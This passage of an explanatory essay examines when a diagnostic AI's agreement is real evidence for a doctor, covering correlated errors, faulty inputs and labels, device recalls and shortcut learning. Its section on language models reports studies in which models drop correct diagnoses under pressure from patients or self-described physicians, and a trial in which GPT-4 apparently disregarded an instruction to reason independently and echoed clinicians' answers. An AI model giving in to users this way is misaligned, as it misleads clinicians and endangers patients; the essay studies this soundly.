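Of the 93 diagnoses that matched the AI's wrong answer, only 12 had switched from right to wrong. In the other 81, the pathologist had also been wrong when working alone. Thirty-six of these came from the three tasks with only two possible answers, where a pathologist who was wrong alone must have given the same wrong answer as the AI. The other 45 came from the fourth task, which had five possible organs. There, a pathologist could have named one wrong organ alone and then switched to the AI's wrong organ, which would be a sign of influence, but the published counts don't show how often this happened.

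The 77.5% therefore overstates how often the AI misled people. The rate was also higher than 12 out of 120 suggests, because the pathologist had been right without the AI in only 34 of those readings and switched in 12 of them, or about a third. As with the changed estimates in the tumour-cell experiment, some of these switches might have happened on any second look. These counts may also miss some harm, if the AI's agreement discouraged pathologists from reconsidering wrong answers they would otherwise have corrected.

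In the unaided readings, pathologists also tended to make errors on the same cases as the AI. They were wrong in 72% of readings (86 of 120) where the AI was wrong, compared with 15% (797 of 5,144) where it was right. If the errors had been independent, these percentages would have been about the same. Half of the pathologists had seen the AI's answers four weeks earlier, and remembering them could explain part of the gap, but the researchers found no clear sign that one round affected the next.

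The three tasks with two possible answers produced 3,984 pairs of unaided diagnosis and AI prediction. The pathologist and the AI agreed in 3,392 pairs and were both wrong in 39 of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong together about 10 times. The AI's predictions were wrong 1.6% of the time overall, and 1.1% of the time when a pathologist working alone had reached the same answer. Independent errors would have lowered the second figure to about 0.3%. The pathologist's agreement therefore made the AI's answer more reliable, but by much less than her own accuracy would suggest. These figures depend on only eight cases in which the AI was wrong, and a different eight could give a noticeably different result.

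The study can't show whether the pathologists and the AI made the same errors because the cases were hard or because the AI was trained on labels that shared the pathologists' habits. At least some of the data used to develop the AI came from the hospital where the eight pathologists work, so its labels may reflect how diagnoses are made there. For the frozen tissue, at least, the correct answer came from the final diagnosis on properly fixed tissue, which is better evidence than the pathologists had. Even there, pathologists reading without the AI were wrong in 13 of the 16 readings where the AI was wrong, although those 16 readings came from just two cases.

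### Language models that echo the doctor

Unlike the output of image software, an LLM's answer can depend on the doctor's opinion if she types it into the prompt.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues found signs of this in the 70-clinician trial described earlier (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). The cases were vignettes drawn from real patients, and the system was a version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven clinicians read its analysis before answering. The other 43 wrote their own answers first, then pasted them into the system with the case. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering anything the clinician had written.

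In the trial, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, while those who saw it second scored 75% before consulting it and 82% after. These scores are based on a 19-point scale that also gives credit for supporting evidence and sensible next steps, so they are not the share of patients who received the right diagnosis. The AI alone averaged 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who saw it second (p = 0.026).

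While reading the transcripts, the researchers suspected that the system was not following the instruction to work independently. They took a sample of 29 cases from each group, matched by vignette, and checked whether the AI's list of five possible diagnoses included all three that a clinician had initially proposed. It did in 3% of cases when the AI had not received the clinician's answers and in 48% when it had. For recommended next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%.

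The AI's output moved towards the clinician's stated diagnoses, though not necessarily towards error, since many of those diagnoses may have been reasonable. The comparison also doesn't show whether the AI's top choice changed. It was an unplanned analysis of 58 cases from only two vignettes, and another LLM judged which diagnoses matched. The trial ended in January 2025, so newer models may behave differently. Still, a clinician who finds all her ideas on the AI's list should take little reassurance from it if she had already given them to the AI. In both groups, at least 96% of participants said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of possible diagnoses.

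Researchers call an LLM's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy, and several recent studies measure it using claims known to be wrong. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine LLMs 1,391 cases and asked for ranked diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any medical information. On average, the models switched to the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the wrong diagnosis was a plausible alternative to the right one. A doctor's mistakes are more likely to be plausible in this way.

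The two most resistant models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, switched to the plausible wrong diagnosis the patient suggested in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations. But GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, usually to something the patient had not suggested. An LLM may therefore drop its first answer when a doctor argues with it, without adopting hers, and this change is little evidence of whether either answer is right.

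The worked example shows roughly how much this weakens the evidence from agreement. If an LLM consulted independently were as accurate as the AI in that example, its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 9. Now suppose the doctor states her diagnosis and keeps insisting on it, and the LLM switches to it in 32.1% of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed, whether she is right or wrong. It then agrees with her in 93% of the cases where she is right and 39% of those where she is wrong. The likelihood ratio falls to 2.4, and the probability of disease after both say yes is 83% instead of 94.7%. For the most resistant model, which switched in 10.7% of cases, the probability is 90%. These rates come from simulated patients and three turns of pressure, so agreement might be weakened less when a doctor mentions her diagnosis only once.

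Doctors may sway an LLM's answers more than patients do. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five LLMs on 500 medical questions, in 1.2 million trials in which a user made a false claim. When the user challenged a correct answer, the models switched to the false claim 9.01% of the time if the user claimed to be a physician and 5.05% if the user was a layperson. The rates varied more between models, from 0.4% to 14.1% overall.

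The models also accepted the claim more often when it came after a correct answer (6.99% of trials, averaged over all users) than when it was part of the original question (2.53%). The lower rate is reassuring for a doctor who states her view at the start and doesn't argue. But the questions had answers on US government health websites, and an uncertain diagnosis may leave more room for her opinion to sway the model.

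A doctor's influence on an LLM can also be useful. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) compares LLMs' diagnoses before and after a clinician argues for a different one, and its title indicates that this influence can help or harm. An LLM that moves towards a good doctor's diagnosis may well become more accurate, but it becomes less useful as a check on her because its answer now depends partly on hers.

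A doctor can steer an AI toward a diagnosis without arguing for it. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed LLMs' answers to patients' questions that rested on false assumptions. They found that when a question assumed a particular diagnosis, such as lymphoma, the LLM tended to discuss that disease without first examining the wider symptoms. The study concerned patients, but a doctor's question can also assume a diagnosis. If she asks how to treat a patient's lymphoma, she may get a detailed answer without any check on whether the patient has lymphoma.

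## The assumption that the system was built correctly

In the worked example, which took the AI's accuracy as given, agreement from an AI with independent errors raised the probability of disease from 66.7% to 94.7%. If an unnoticed fault had cut the AI's sensitivity and specificity from 0.90 to 0.60, its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. The probability would then rise only to 75%, but the doctor would see the same result on her screen.

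A correctly built system uses the right inputs, computes what its developers intended, and predicts what its users think it predicts. This depends on six parts, and different organisations are often responsible for different parts.

| Part | Example of a fault | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | The viewer opens the previous patient's scan | An ordinary scan, but of the wrong person |
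| Mapping of clinical codes to inputs | The software doesn't recognise one of the codes for a heart condition | A risk score that is a little too low |
| Labels | The training data list missed cases as healthy | Low scores for similar patients |
| Quantity predicted | The system predicts cost, and the hospital reads it as illness | A plausible ranking of patients |
| Installation | Staff copy an alert threshold from another hospital | Fewer or more alerts than there should be |
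| Later updates | A new version changes what a score of 30 means | The same display as before |

If a fault crashes the program or produces a risk of 140%, it is obvious and someone calls the vendor. The faults in the table can last much longer, because the software calculates a risk from whatever numbers it receives and the result still falls within the usual range. A clinician who sees a risk of 8% can't tell from the number alone whether it is correct.

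A doctor often can't tell from one patient's outcome whether a device works correctly. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease he turns out not to have. The device may still be working correctly, since one in five patients with that score should not have the disease. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with it, but only someone who collects all 100 results can see that.

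### A heart-risk calculator with the wrong inputs

QRISK2 estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. It is a conventional risk formula rather than machine learning, and doctors and academics developed it from the records of British family doctors (GPs) and socio-economic data. It is relevant because any AI tool that takes its inputs from a patient's record can fail in the same way.

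GPs' software stores diagnoses as codes. The QRISK2 calculator used the Read 2 coding scheme, whereas SystmOne, TPP's records system, used CTV3. To build QRISK2 into SystmOne, TPP needed a list matching the two schemes' codes. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's account that the tool already lacked some clinical codes before it was integrated, and that errors in the mapping made the problem worse.

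Suppose a patient has a heart condition that raises her risk, but her record has it under a code missing from the list. The calculator therefore leaves the condition out and returns 9% instead of 12%. NHS guidance recommends offering statins to people whose risk exceeds 10% if lifestyle changes don't work. Her GP sees 9%, an ordinary score, and doesn't offer her statins.

The GP could have caught the error. According to an NHS England letter reprinted in Pulse's *In full*, the fault arose when the calculator filled in its fields from the patient's record, or when practices searched their records by QRISK2 score. The score was unaffected if a GP cleared the fields and typed in the history, or if anyone used the online version. But filling in the fields automatically saves time, and a busy GP has little reason to retype a history to check a number that looks fine.

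Scores may have been wrong from 2009. TPP identified the errors in April 2016, and Management in Practice reports that the regulator heard about them on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May. TPP had a corrected version in place by 9 June. The company put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000 across 2,600 practices, which is about 100 per practice over some seven years, or roughly one a month. With so few wrong scores, some too high and others too low, no single GP was likely to see a pattern.

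The harm was probably small. The regulator, the MHRA (2016), called the overall risk to patients low, and TPP expected that only a "handful" had crossed a treatment threshold because of the error. But correcting the formula didn't resolve every case. If a patient had started statins after a score that was too high, they would since have lowered her cholesterol, so her GP could no longer work out her untreated score.

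### Predicting cost instead of illness

A system can have correct code and correct inputs and still predict the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as more nursing time. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but the developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Cost is easy to measure from insurance claims, and sicker patients usually cost more.

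But cost also depends on how much care people get. Black patients in the study cost less on average than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. So at the same score, Black patients were typically sicker than white patients. At the cutoff for automatic consideration, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would have raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

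A doctor who looked up her patients a year later would have found that those with high scores had needed expensive care. Testing the algorithm against cost would have shown the same. The researchers discovered the problem because they could compare thousands of patients' scores with their diagnoses and test results. When they worked with the developer to make the algorithm predict a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone, the disparity fell by 84%.

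This algorithm allocated help rather than diagnosing patients, but a diagnostic tool can have the same fault. If developers train a system to predict which patients will have a biopsy, for example, it will predict doctors' decisions to order biopsies. Those decisions correlate with cancer strongly enough that the output looks like a cancer score.

### Labels taken from bills

Even when developers choose the right disease to predict, the labels can be wrong. Hospitals hold millions of billing codes, which cost almost nothing to use as labels. A billing code shows that someone recorded a diagnosis to be paid for treating it. Patients whose disease nobody recognised have no code for it, and misdiagnosed patients may have a code for a disease they don't have.

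Take 100 patients with the same unusual symptoms. Twenty have sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, but doctors recognise it in only five and bill for those. If the system gives all 100 the same score *s*, the average cost, by the training measure described earlier, is

−0.05 log *s* − 0.95 log(1 − *s*)

which is lowest at *s* = 0.05. The true figure is 0.20. The system has learned how often doctors record sepsis in such patients. As with labels taken from radiologists' reports, a test against the same kind of label would not expose the error.

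The best-known system trained this way is the sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic records software. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan, who helped test the model, explains its labels in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. It dated the start of each case to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

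It also used antibiotics as an input. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) points out that by the time such treatments appear in the record, clinicians already suspect sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics and then sees the score rise may take the rise as confirmation, even though her own order could have caused it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The study used a definition of sepsis closer to the official US ones and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Its main measure was the area under the curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better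 than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

Of every 100 hospital stays, about seven involved sepsis. The model sent alerts for nearly 20, and roughly two of those (12%) were sepsis cases. It missed around two-thirds of sepsis cases, and for those patients the doctor saw no alert, just as she would for a patient without sepsis.

Singh himself says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and counted 5,832, 2,366 and 3,881 cases of sepsis. The AUROC of a later version of Epic's model ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across the definitions. A different definition could therefore explain part of the gap between Epic's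 figures and Michigan's. Even so, the model is of little use as a second opinion when its alert follows the doctor's own suspicion, because the alert then tells her little.

Other hospitals got similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, with large differences between sites.

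Epic replaced the model in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company adopted Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can also train the new version on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. This time the outside results were about as good as Epic's own (0.83 to 0.86). The AUROC was only slightly lower, between 0.80 and 0.90, when the test counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

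The new version still gives many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. In 2026 an Epic spokesperson told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that critical findings came largely from first-generation models. That is true, but the findings still matter to doctors whose hospitals use those models.

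The new labels still depend partly on doctors. To identify Sepsis-3 from records, the researchers required both a body fluid culture and antibiotics as a sign that someone suspected infection. If nobody did, the patient counts as not having sepsis, however ill she was.

Labels from specialists avoid the quirks of billing, but specialists disagree. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses multiple myeloma, a blood cancer diagnosed partly by whether at least 10% of the cells in the bone marrow are abnormal plasma cells. Experienced doctors classify borderline cells differently. If developers settle each disagreement by majority vote, the final label no longer shows that the cell was borderline. Gitau concludes that 94% accuracy on such labels doesn't mean the system matches clinical reality 94% of the time. This seems right, though it matters much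 less when a later biopsy or operation can settle the diagnosis.

### Installation and updates

A hospital can introduce faults into a system that worked well when it left the developer. For the new Epic model, Dutta and colleagues had to match each input to its equivalent in their own hospitals' records. The same kind of work went wrong with QRISK2, and each hospital group that trains the Epic model locally has to do it again.

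The scores don't carry over between hospitals either. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues would have needed alert thresholds of 14, 29, 35 and 37. A patient with a score of 30 would set off an alert at only two of them. A doctor who moves between hospitals could easily misread a familiar score.

Software can also go into use without regulatory clearance. In December 2025 Siemens began a recall to remove three brain-scan applications from some of its CT scanners because the FDA had never cleared them, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1242-2026* (2026). One of them, syngo.CT ASPECTS, shares its name with a score doctors use to grade early stroke damage. The recall entry doesn't establish that the applications used machine learning or gave wrong results, but a doctor who found them on a hospital scanner would naturally have assumed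 a regulator had reviewed them.

In May 2026 GE Healthcare warned hospitals that a fault in the code of its AW Server imaging software might cause it to open the previous patient's exam when a user selected a new one. The FDA notes that no error message appeared and that a doctor could report on the wrong patient's images. The notice doesn't mention AI, but an AI tool that received images through a similar fault could analyse them correctly and still give the wrong answer for the patient.

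Accuracy figures for one version of a system may not hold after an update. A system can also become less accurate even if its software stays the same. Babic and colleagues describe two ways this happens: the mix of patients shifts, or the relationship between patients' characteristics and the disease changes.

### How often faults come to light

Manufacturers have recalled few AI devices. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to its recall database and found that 60 of them (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices out of 903 (4.8%) over a slightly shorter period.

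In the study by Lee and colleagues, manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. This suggests that hospitals are finding faults that testing before sale should have caught.

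Many of these faults may have nothing to do with the AI, because the FDA's list includes scanners and other hardware. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but for 2.1% of software sold on its own. Software may be more reliable, but its faults may also go unnoticed more often, because a broken machine is much easier to notice than a score that is too low.

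Both studies looked at whether devices with less clinical evidence had more recalls. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the link was weaker and quite uncertain. Neither study can show that better testing would have prevented the recalls.

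Reports of individual incidents are even harder to interpret. US manufacturers, importers and hospitals must tell the FDA about certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, while individual doctors report voluntarily. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports linked to 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Two products account for 594 of them, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor. This may be because their manufacturers report more conscientiously, not because the products are worse. Nobody records how often each device is used, so failure rates can't be calculated.

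*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives a smaller count of 489 events from 36 devices, including 30 injuries and one death.

Details in the reports are often missing or misleading. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked a date. Two were listed in the database as deaths, but nothing indicated that the device had contributed to either. Another concerned a heart scan analysis that was wrongly negative, a mistake the company traced to a human analyst.

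The larger problem is that most AI errors are never reported. Manufacturers must report a malfunction if a repeat of it would probably kill or seriously injure a patient, but someone must first notice it. The cancers in scans that the German mammography software tagged as normal don't necessarily count as malfunctions, because no screening software catches every cancer. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless, as Babic and colleagues point out, and nobody files a report about that. Recall counts also leave out some faults, because companies can fix software through updates that they don't label as recalls.

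### The comparison with laboratory analysers

Doctors act every day on results from blood analysers they have never inspected. Few could explain how the machine measures potassium, but people don't generally consider their trust misplaced. Why should they need to inspect an AI?

Clinicians' trust in a laboratory analyser rests on a routine that would expose many faults quickly. Technicians run control samples with known concentrations through the machine and plot the results. If a control lands more than three standard deviations from its expected value, which happens by chance about three times in 1,000, laboratories commonly hold back patients' results until someone finds the cause. US federal rules generally require laboratories to run controls on each day of testing. Outside organisations also send laboratories samples without revealing what they contain, then check the answers. And a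 doctor who gets an impossible potassium level for a patient who looks well will usually repeat the test.

AI tools undergo much less of this checking. The 510(k) route does not require testing on patients before sale, and Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without first validating them on their own patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that manufacturers had published no results of a safety assessment for 71.8% of devices. The radiology societies' statement by Brady and colleagues recommends testing AI on the patients it will be used on and monitoring its accuracy afterwards, but this recommendation is much weaker than a rule that stops the machine from being used.

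Hospitals could copy part of the laboratory routine quite cheaply by running a fixed set of old cases through the system every day and checking that the scores stay the same. This would catch an unannounced update. It could also have exposed the QRISK2 error, if the correct answers were known and the records passed through the hospital's own software. It would not reveal that the hospital's patients had changed, or that the system had learned a shortcut that also works on the old cases.

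It also wouldn't catch wrong labels if the answers to the test cases came from the same kind of source as the labels. A laboratory can buy a control sample with a known amount of potassium, but for sepsis, the hospital would first have to decide which definition makes an answer correct.

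## The assumption that the system understands the disease

A system with sound code and accurate labels may still base its output on something that merely accompanies the disease. So a doctor who takes its agreement as confirmation also assumes that the system understands the disease.

*Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) includes a test question that shows what understanding would add. A patient who takes blood thinners has become less alert. Doctors learn to order a head CT for such patients because blood thinners make bleeding in the brain more likely. But this patient has anencephaly, which the question treats as having no brain at all, so bleeding in the brain is impossible. The right answer is to gather more information. Someone who has learned only that drowsiness and blood thinners go with a head CT will order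 the scan, because they don't know the reason for it and can't see that it doesn't apply here.

Understanding a disease also means knowing which facts are irrelevant to the diagnosis. If a patient with suspected appendicitis mentions that he moved house last month, his doctor's estimate of how likely appendicitis is should not change. A good doctor also recognises when a case is unlike any she has seen, and slows down or asks a colleague.

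A system can imitate that caution by reporting how unsure it is. Gitau describes a bone marrow cell that a model rates 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be a different, immature cell. If the display shows only "plasma cell", the doctor doesn't learn how close the call was. When a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Developers can also make it decline to answer when its confidence is low. But Gitau notes that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Even confidence levels that are accurate on average for familiar cases may be far off for an unfamiliar one.

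A diagnostic system is trained to match the labels in its data, so it can learn any pattern that improves the match, whether or not that pattern reflects the disease. Sometimes it learns the same pattern a doctor would point to, and then it is hard to say what the system lacks. Philosophers can disagree about whether to call this understanding. For a doctor, the difference between learning the pattern and understanding the disease starts to matter when the pattern no longer reliably indicates the disease.

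### Two systems with the same test score

Two hypothetical systems detect a lung disease on chest X-rays. One responds to the shadow that the disease casts on the lung, and the other to the type of X-ray machine. The second system works well at the hospital that supplied its training data, because staff there use a portable machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, and most of those patients have the disease.

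Of 1,000 patients at this hospital, 200 have the disease. Staff use the portable machine for 180 of those 200, and for 80 of the 800 healthy patients. The lesion reader also marks 180 diseased and 80 healthy patients, though not all the same people. A new hospital buys both systems. Its staff use the portable machine for half of the patients with the disease and half of those without it.

| | Lesion reader | Scanner reader |
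|---|---|---|
| Training hospital: diseased patients marked | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Training hospital: healthy patients marked | 80 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| New hospital: diseased patients marked | 180 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| New hospital: healthy patients marked | 80 of 800 | 400 of 800 |

Both systems have a sensitivity and specificity of 90% at the training hospital, so a buyer who saw only those figures could not tell them apart.

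If the disease looks the same at the new hospital, a positive result from the lesion reader still has a likelihood ratio of 9 there. A positive result from the scanner reader has a ratio of 0.5/0.5, or 1. As in the earlier worked example, the lesion reader's agreement would raise the probability of disease from 66.7% to 94.7% if its errors were independent of the doctor's. The scanner reader's agreement would leave the probability at 66.7%, but the doctor would see the same mark on her screen in both cases.

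The scanner reader may be a poor second opinion even at the training hospital, where it is accurate. The doctor there probably knows that her patient was too ill to come to the X-ray department. If she allowed for that in her own diagnosis, the scanner reader's agreement adds little, because it is based on information she has already used.

### Shortcuts in real systems

The type of machine is a shortcut, a feature that is correlated with the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. Researchers have found real shortcuts very similar to this one, and the best-known is older than deep learning.

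*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUROC (the measure used for the sepsis model) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler formula. But another system, which produced rules that people could read, had learned a rule from the same data that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

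The pattern in the data was real, because asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A test on past patients would therefore have counted the asthma patients' low risk scores as correct. If a hospital had used those scores to decide whom to send home, it would have denied these patients the care that kept their risk low. The project's members chose the less accurate logistic regression for use with patients because they couldn't tell what else the neural network had learned.

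Caruana and colleagues later used data on 14,199 pneumonia patients to build a model that displays the effect of each factor as a graph. The model was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but doctors could see and remove it.

*Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a model similar to the scanner reader. The study used about 158,000 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University's hospitals. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. A model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUROC of 0.93 on new X-rays from those two sources, but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana.

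The researchers also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without examining the lungs, gives an AUROC of 0.86, because about nine in ten of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of those without it came from the NIH. This shows how much a model could gain by using the hospital to predict pneumonia, but it doesn't prove that the pneumonia model did so.

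During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so anything that distinguished the two collections also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained models this way in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*. The models' AUROC was above 0.99 on X-rays from the same collections but about 0.7 on X-rays from elsewhere. To find out why, the researchers mapped which pixels most affected the models' output, and edited images to see how the output changed. The models responded to the letters that mark the patient's left and right sides, to the edges of the image and to how the patient was positioned.

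DeGrave and colleagues also warned that testing a system at a new hospital may not expose a shortcut, because the shortcut may work there too. If most hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients, a system that recognizes the type of machine rather than the disease will do well at most hospitals, but it will fail at one that changes this routine.

Much larger models still take shortcuts. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested leading general-purpose models on medical exam questions with the accompanying images removed. The models often still chose the right answer, so they must have used the wording of the question and the answer options, or general knowledge of which diseases are common. This mostly shows that such exams are a poor measure of how well a model reads images. It is little evidence of whether a commercial mammography product relies on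 the type of machine. A hospital could check that by comparing the product's accuracy across its own machines, departments and groups of patients.

That comparison is worth making even when overall accuracy is excellent. Gitau points out that a model for bone marrow cells might do well on typical plasma cells and fail on plasmablastic ones, which are most common in aggressive disease. If 95% of the cells in a test are typical, and the model gets 97% of those right but only 40% of the unusual ones, its overall accuracy is still 94%.

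### Revising a diagnosis when new facts arrive

An LLM reading a written case can use a familiar phrase as a shortcut, such as "blood thinners" in the anencephaly question, much as an image model can use signs of which X-ray machine took the picture. Researchers can test whether a model does more than match phrases by adding a fact to a case and checking whether its answer changes by the right amount.

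Medical schools already examine students this way, with script concordance tests. In 2025 Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues published a version for LLMs in *NEJM AI*. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 questions from ten collections, covering several specialties and countries. Each question presents a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a fact. The test-taker rates how the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, or the case for the treatment, from −2 (much lower) to +2 (much higher). A panel of experts has answered the same questions.

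In the usual scoring method, an answer earns credit in proportion to the number of experts who chose it. Suppose six of ten experts choose 0, meaning that a new fact changes nothing, three choose −1 and one chooses −2. An answer of 0 then earns a full point, −1 earns half a point (3/6), −2 earns 1/6, and +1 or +2 earns nothing.

McCoy's team tested ten models. OpenAI's o3 did best with 67.8%, according to a summary of the study, PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* GPT-4o scored 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The team compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 fully qualified attending physicians. The reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering, matched or beat students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents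 or attending physicians.

The models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. The University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) reports that they often failed to recognise when a fact was irrelevant.

Small mistakes of this kind add up. An irrelevant fact has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave the odds unchanged. If a model treats each of three irrelevant facts as doubling the odds, it raises the probability of disease from 20% (odds of 0.25) to 66.7% (odds of 2). In the worked example, the probability rose that far only after a positive reading by the doctor.

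The scores need careful interpretation, though, because they measure agreement with a panel of experts, not with the patient's actual condition. A model that revises its estimate in the right direction but chooses +2 where the experts chose +1 loses much of the credit, so part of its low score may come from how it uses the scale. Scale use can't explain the errors on irrelevant facts, where any change to the estimate is a mistake.

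It is also unclear whether, as PcMED Project suggests, training a model to reason step by step makes it less flexible. The reasoning model o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, but the top scorer, o3, is one too.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and researchers have extended the format. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes the ER-Reason benchmark, with 787 script concordance questions based on emergency department records.

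Shidara and colleagues tested newer models for a related weakness, the tendency to apply a familiar rule where it doesn't fit. The anencephaly case is one of the 100 questions they wrote. Earlier models without step-by-step reasoning did badly on these questions. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 75%, and five physicians averaged 66%. With only five physicians, the differences between their average and the scores of Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast were not statistically significant. These results are good evidence that newer models cope better with misleading cues. They don't show that the models handle small or irrelevant pieces of evidence correctly, because each question contains a single decisive fact.

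Most of the physicians were wrong on 20 of the questions. Claude 4.1 Opus was reliably right on 55% of these and reliably wrong on 25%. The comparison makes the model look better than it should, because the researchers picked these questions on the basis that most physicians got them wrong. Still, a tool that is often right where doctors tend to be wrong is useful as a second opinion, and these results give more reason than the lung pathology study did to hope that AI and doctors make independent errors.

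An LLM's reliability also depends on the stage of the case. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo describe a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues that took 21 LLMs through 29 vignettes step by step. The models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at listing possible diagnoses early on, when they tended to settle on one too soon. Newer models generally did better, but even the best, Grok 4 and GPT-5, scored 78% on the study's overall measure, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the research. A doctor should therefore give an LLM's agreement less weight ten minutes into seeing a patient than after the test results are back.

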